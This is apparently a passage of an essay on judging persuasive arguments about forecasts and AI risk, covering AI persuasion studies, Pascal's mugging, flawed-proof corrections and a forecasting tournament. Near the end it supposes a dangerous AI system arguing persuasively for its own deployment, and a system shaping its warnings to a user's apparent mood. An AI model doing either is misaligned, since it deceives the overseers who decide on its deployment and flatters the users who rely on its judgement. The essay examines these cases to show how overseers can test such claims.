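*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring this ratio for forecasts. Participants answered ten two-choice questions while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. About a third of the questions were forecasts, such as whether it would rain in Phoenix on a certain day or whether the S&P 500 would close higher. Nobody knew the outcomes yet, so the researchers defined the right answer as the one that continued the past two weeks' trend. The trend did continue for 14 of the 18 forecasts.

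Across all the questions, people ended up with Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right one and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one. That is a ratio of about 1.9, but much of the difference comes from easy questions, such as whether the author of *1984* was called Orwell or Orchard. The published averages imply that the rates were about 78% and 57% on the forecasts alone, a ratio of roughly 1.4. At that ratio, a 1% estimate would rise only to about 1.4%.

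These rates include people who would have given the same answer without persuasion. A comparison with people who took the quiz alone, and got 70.2% right, corrects for this. Accuracy was 12.2 points higher than in that group when Claude argued for right answers and 15.1 points lower when it argued for wrong ones, so Claude misled people about as well as it informed them, or better.

Claude also sounded more confident than the human persuaders, who used hedging words about 40% more often. Liu and colleagues suspect this confidence explains part of its success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and Hackenburg and colleagues have since found AI systems more persuasive than champion debaters.

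AI can still be useful for forecasting. *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that AI assistants improved people's forecasts, but those assistants were there to advise, and nobody had told them to argue for a particular answer.

### Good stories and long chains

People usually describe a catastrophe or a golden age as a story in which one event leads to the next. A well-told story can seem more probable than its outcome alone, although it cannot be more probable.

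Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in a 1983 paper that adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more probable, an error they named the conjunction fallacy. At a forecasting congress in 1982, they asked some participants, most of them professional analysts, for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would also suspend relations that year. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Both events together can't be more probable than the suspension alone, because the suspension happens whenever both do.

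The invasion supplied a reason for the break, so the analysts could picture it. If a story reveals a route to disaster that the listener hadn't thought of, she should raise her estimate of the disaster. But her estimate of the disaster happening by any route must be at least as high as her estimate of the story. If someone describes an AI system that copies itself to a rented server, earns money by fraud and pays a laboratory to make a virus, each added detail makes the scene more vivid but less probable. The same is true of a detailed account of how AI will cure cancer by 2035.

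A long argument can mislead even when each step is plausible. If an argument has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are true is about 35%. A listener who accepts each step may still feel about 90% sure of the whole argument.

A critic can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. An even chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance of winning the nomination, which he went on to win.

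One problem with this method is that the stages weren't independent. A candidate who survives the first two has proved stronger than expected, so his chances at the third should go up. If the six chances had been 50%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 90% and 95%, the product would have been about 22%. People who multiply probabilities also tend to avoid numbers like 95%, even for steps that are nearly certain once the earlier ones have happened.

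Multiplying the probabilities of each step also tests only one route to an outcome. A burglar is unlikely to climb the back fence, find the dog asleep and come in through the bathroom window, but this doesn't make a burglary unlikely. The same method can also make disaster look likely. If safety depends on ten independent precautions that each have a 90% chance of working, there is only a 35% chance that all of them work. A forecaster can guard against both errors by also estimating the outcome directly. If the two estimates are far apart, at least one of them is wrong.

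### Refusing to be argued into things

Some people respond by declining to follow arguments they can't judge. The blogger Scott Alexander defends this habit in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic disasters, and found him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct too, as did the replies to them, and this went on for several rounds.

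Alexander got out of this by reading other cranks. Several were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted each other, so most had to be wrong. He concluded that he couldn't tell true from false in this field and should take the word of archaeology professors. If someone now shows him a brilliant case that the Bronze Age went differently, he will agree that it makes sense but not change his mind. He points out that Bayes' rule requires this of a person who finds false arguments as convincing as true ones.

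His argument is stronger than it may sound because he tested himself. By reading a range of incompatible theories, he learned roughly how often he felt convinced by something false, which most people don't know about themselves. Anyone can repeat the test with an AI system by asking it for the best case for each of several conflicting forecasts. If all the cases seem convincing, then finding one convincing is little reason to believe it.

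Alexander's policy is narrower than its name suggests. He trusts his own reasoning in most matters and distrusts it mainly for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. But he thinks taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99% of people 99% of the time, because any swindler could talk people who do so into anything.

### Pascal's mugging

When the stakes are large enough, it can seem necessary to act even on an unconvincing argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) presents this problem as a short dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with far more money than it holds. Pascal refuses, observing that the more the man promises, the less likely he is to pay.

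The mugger then claims to have magical powers and to be able to grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that he has these powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion ($10^{-16}$). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion ($10^{18}$) happy days. Pascal values the wallet's contents at one happy day, so his expected gain is

$$10^{18}\times10^{-16}-1=99\text{ days}$$

He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

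The mugger wins by getting Pascal to name a probability before hearing the reward. Pascal's first instinct, to believe a bigger promise less, was better. It is easy to add zeros to a promise, and if belief falls at least as fast as the promise grows, no promise is big enough to justify handing over the wallet. But it is hard to prove that belief should always fall this fast. Another reply is that a different stranger might be just as likely to reward Pascal for keeping his wallet, in which case the two remote possibilities cancel out. In Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value, and the two discuss how far this would protect him.

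Pascal's mugging is harder to dismiss when it doesn't rely on magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He argues, plausibly, that everyday actions have a tiny chance of affecting humanity's fate, and that humanity's future could be enormous.

Critics sometimes call warnings about AI a mugging of this sort. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection is irrelevant because the probabilities of disaster that people claim for AI are far from tiny. This is right about a claimed 5% chance of disaster, which may be wrong but doesn't need astronomical stakes to matter. But the argument becomes a mugging when a speaker who can't defend the 5% falls back on "even one in a billion would be enough", because it then depends on the enormous size of the stakes.

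### When a reassuring argument may be flawed

Very small probabilities cause trouble for reassuring arguments as well. In Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's *Probing the Improbable* (2008), the example is a report that puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's reasoning is sound. Let $C$ be the catastrophe, $S$ the case in which the argument is sound and $F$ the case in which it is flawed. The probability a reader needs is

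$$P(C)=P(S)\,P(C\mid S)+P(F)\,P(C\mid F)$$

Suppose there is a seemingly solid proof that the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the proof has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times larger than the original estimate. So the proof supports an estimate no lower than about one in a million.

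Making the proof stronger on its own terms doesn't help. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. If $10^{-40}$ replaces one in a billion in the formula, the answer is still one in a million.

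The chance that the report contains a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals give, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make serious mistakes when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. Their model left out a reaction, so the test yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

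An earlier accelerator in New York State provides a closer case. Physicists argued in about 30 steps that the risk of it turning the Earth into "strange matter" was less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed. It did turn out to have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays haven't destroyed the Earth, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. The accelerator ran for five years before anyone pointed this out.

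After repairing the argument, Max Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators at below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a correct conclusion, so the formula's result depends heavily on $P(C\mid F)$, the risk if the argument fails. That term is the weakest part of the formula because hardly anyone knows how to estimate it, and the figure of one in a thousand is only an illustration.

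Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* reports that Mangano raised a version of this objection when Ord presented the work, protesting that he could apply the one-in-a-thousand figure to everything. Ord answered that the analysis was only for experiments that threaten humanity's existence, not those whose results people can put right later. That explains when the correction is worth making, but not where the number comes from. The paper's better answer is that nobody knows of a way in which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. The formula matters when there is a specific mechanism to worry about and the only protection is an argument.

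### The same formula applied to alarm

Ord and colleagues note that the correction raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. The table applies it to some reassuring and alarming arguments, with made-up figures in the last three rows.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
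| None ("impossible") | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.99% |
| 90% | 70% | 2% | 28% |
| 90% | 99% | 0.1% | 1% |

Suppose someone hears a powerful argument that catastrophe is 90% likely. If she thinks such arguments are sound three times in ten, she should put the chance of catastrophe at 28%. If she thinks they are sound only once in a hundred, she should put it at 1%. Even a 1% chance of losing everything would justify a great deal of work, so discounting the argument this way can make the warning much less alarming without making it reasonable to ignore.

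The formula depends on the chance that the argument is sound, and a persuader can influence the listener's estimate of that chance. Nobody can look it up for a long argument about the future, so the listener relies on how sound the argument seems. If she feels equally sure of sound and unsound arguments, she should think this one about as likely to be sound as others of its kind, even if it is made well.

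### A tournament in which few people moved

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts in fields related to existential risk or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They estimated the chances of various disasters, exchanged arguments, and could earn money for persuading others.

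According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert's final estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6%, and the median superforecaster's was 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants, even the most active, changed their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI in particular. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. The groups also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that might settle the disagreement, but the answer to one of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one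 percentage point.

To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as probable if the concerned group is right as if it is wrong. Jones and colleagues found a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 for confident people. If each argument were that strong, the sceptic would need about 20 independent ones. On this calculation, it would have been strange if a few months of discussion had closed the gap.

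Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, give a less flattering explanation of the tournament. They think participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on long-range questions, where no result would show they were wrong. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts only for the long run, and they overestimated how worried others were. That fits the explanation, though it would also fit a sincere belief that the danger is decades away.

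Commenting on the results, one participant said they had forgotten the details of discussions because replies could take more than a week. Others blamed team loyalties and the difficulty of arguing about complicated subjects in comment threads. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts may also have been unusual, since 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, and many people in that movement regard AI as a leading danger.

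Being hard to persuade protects people from bad arguments, but it also makes their mistakes harder to correct. A 14-minute chat with an AI system can move a voter by 13 points, while the two groups of forecasters stood firm for months. Their estimates were too far apart for both to be close to the best one, so firmness kept at least one group far from it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* has since found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall on 38 short-range questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that language models reached on three tests, while superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Each result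 therefore favours the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of 2 to 3.5. These results should shift a sceptic's estimate of catastrophe by less than that, because they concern the speed of progress, and someone can expect fast progress and little danger.

Estimates of extinction risk may be less reliable than they look. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in ...") gave risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A persuader may therefore be able to change someone's estimate just by rewording the question, without making an argument. Experts and superforecasters are probably less affected by the wording, but the institute hadn't tested them.

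### What it costs to distrust strong arguments

The most obvious danger of ignoring strong arguments is that some of them are true. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at a NASA contractor warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its rockets fail. They relied on scattered evidence and their own judgement because they had no large trials to cite. The launch went ahead, the seals failed, and seven astronauts died. *Big Bang, Low Bar* uses the case to argue that the worse the possible outcome, the less probable it has to be before a warning deserves attention.

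Alexander's policy also favours whatever a person already believes. His own starting point is the views of professors, which is a good one in archaeology. But he admits that a claim sounds "weird" only by the standards of one's own circle, and that in some circles the weird claim is that astrology doesn't work. A believer in astrology who adopted his policy would therefore dismiss astronomers' arguments against astrology. Alexander also concedes that only people without this defence can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. So society needs some of them, though no one can know beforehand which ones will turn out to be cranks.

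When a technology is unprecedented, it isn't clear what to rely on instead of the argument. There is no settled field of experts on machines more capable than people, and an estimate based on past inventions is itself an argument, because it assumes that AI is like them. People who say they are keeping their prior view have often just accepted the first argument they heard.

Perhaps the worst feature of a policy of distrusting arguments is that people can easily apply it selectively. They can say "you can prove anything with arguments" to avoid a conclusion that would cost money or require an apology, but they seldom say it about good news. A fair test is to imagine an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion. Someone who would have accepted that argument can't reject the original one on the grounds that they distrust arguments.

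### Arguments that AI is dangerous, and that it is safe

By this test, a listener should be wary of many arguments that AI will destroy humanity, because they combine a vivid story, a long chain of steps, huge stakes and no early feedback. She should discount them accordingly, but not dismiss them entirely. Even the sceptics in the follow-up to the tournament put the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.12%. If it killed all of the roughly eight billion people alive, the expected loss would be nearly ten million lives. Someone can think this risk worth some expense to reduce without accepting the alarming argument.

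Reassuring arguments need the same treatment. "These systems have caused no catastrophe so far" is weak evidence about stronger systems. A safety report that concludes that a model couldn't do serious harm depends on its tests, its model of how harm happens and its calculations, any of which can be wrong. Claims of vast benefits also deserve suspicion. Someone who says that AI will soon end disease, so that each year of caution means millions more deaths, is using an enormous number to hurry the listener, just as someone who prophesies doom does. People who promise such benefits may also sell AI, and those who warn of doom may depend on donations or attention. Listeners allow for these motives reasonably well when they can see them.

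Arguments about AI are harder to judge when they come from an AI system. A safe system would argue persuasively that it is safe to deploy, but so might a dangerous one that aimed to be deployed. Suppose an overseer is 80% sure that a system is safe, and that its argument would convince her 95% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it were dangerous. After finding the argument convincing, she should be about 81% sure. The two rates are likely to be closer together for more capable systems, so the argument is weaker evidence for the systems she most needs evidence about.

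She shouldn't take an AI system's warnings at face value either. A system might argue that AI is dangerous because it has found a good reason to think so, or because the user sounded worried. In the second case, it would have reassured someone who sounded confident. If she asked for the case on each side without revealing her own view, she would at least see whether the system can argue both equally well.

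It would help to have evidence that differs between safe and dangerous systems, such as a test whose result the system can't predict or influence. An AI system can still be very useful if it points to something people can check themselves. A claim that a certain valve fails below freezing is worth testing no matter who makes it, and the result doesn't depend on how well the system argued.

### Independent checks, reversible steps and a higher bar

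Ord and colleagues recommend independent checks, meaning separate calculations and separate theories that lead to the same answer. They praise a later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for taking this approach. It argued that any black holes would evaporate, that if they didn't, they would keep an electric charge, so existing evidence from cosmic rays would apply to them, and that if both claims were wrong, dense stars would already have shown the damage. If two fully independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

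Real arguments are rarely fully independent. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and one in ten flaws in the first comes with a flaw in the second, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if they were independent. Physicists trained in the same theories can share a mistake, and so can copies of one AI model, which is why asking a chatbot the same question ten times doesn't provide ten independent checks. Ord and colleagues also suggest having one team assess the risk while another tries to show that it is real, with repeated rounds of criticism. Debate between AI systems uses the same idea.

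Checking the argument takes time, so the listener must decide what to do in the meantime. As with checking a piece of work, acting is worthwhile when the probability of the loss times its size exceeds the harm done by acting. Suppose a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm and the listener, after hearing a skilled persuader, puts its probability at 1.1%. Her expected loss is 110 units. Suppose also that a two-month pause would do 20 units of harm, a permanent ban would do 500, and either would prevent the catastrophe. The pause is worthwhile, but the ban isn't unless her estimate exceeds 5%.

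This partly reconciles Alexander with *Big Bang, Low Bar*. An argument too weak to change her beliefs can still justify a small precaution. The bar should be low for investigating a claim or delaying a decision, and high for doing something she can't undo, because that removes any chance of correcting the argument later.

History supports setting a high bar for acting on such arguments. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld a compulsory sterilisation law, and the only justice who dissented gave no reasons. A law student who had researched the period commented under Alexander's essay that nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments. A rule against doing irreversible harm because of a convincing argument would have protected the victims even if nobody at the time could find the flaw.

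The approach has gaps. A mugger can exploit it by asking for one small precaution after another, so it makes sense to limit the total effort and money spent on claims that nobody can check. He can also exaggerate the size of the loss, so the listener should distrust both the probability and the size when they come from the same persuasive source. Inaction can also do irreversible harm. A government that waits for proof of a pandemic may miss the only weeks in which it could have stopped the disease, and people may die while a country delays a vaccine.

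Swindlers often use urgency, so a speaker who insists there is no time to check usually deserves more suspicion. The Challenger engineers really did have only one night, but they were asking NASA to postpone a launch until the weather was warmer. NASA could have agreed to that without believing that the seals would fail.
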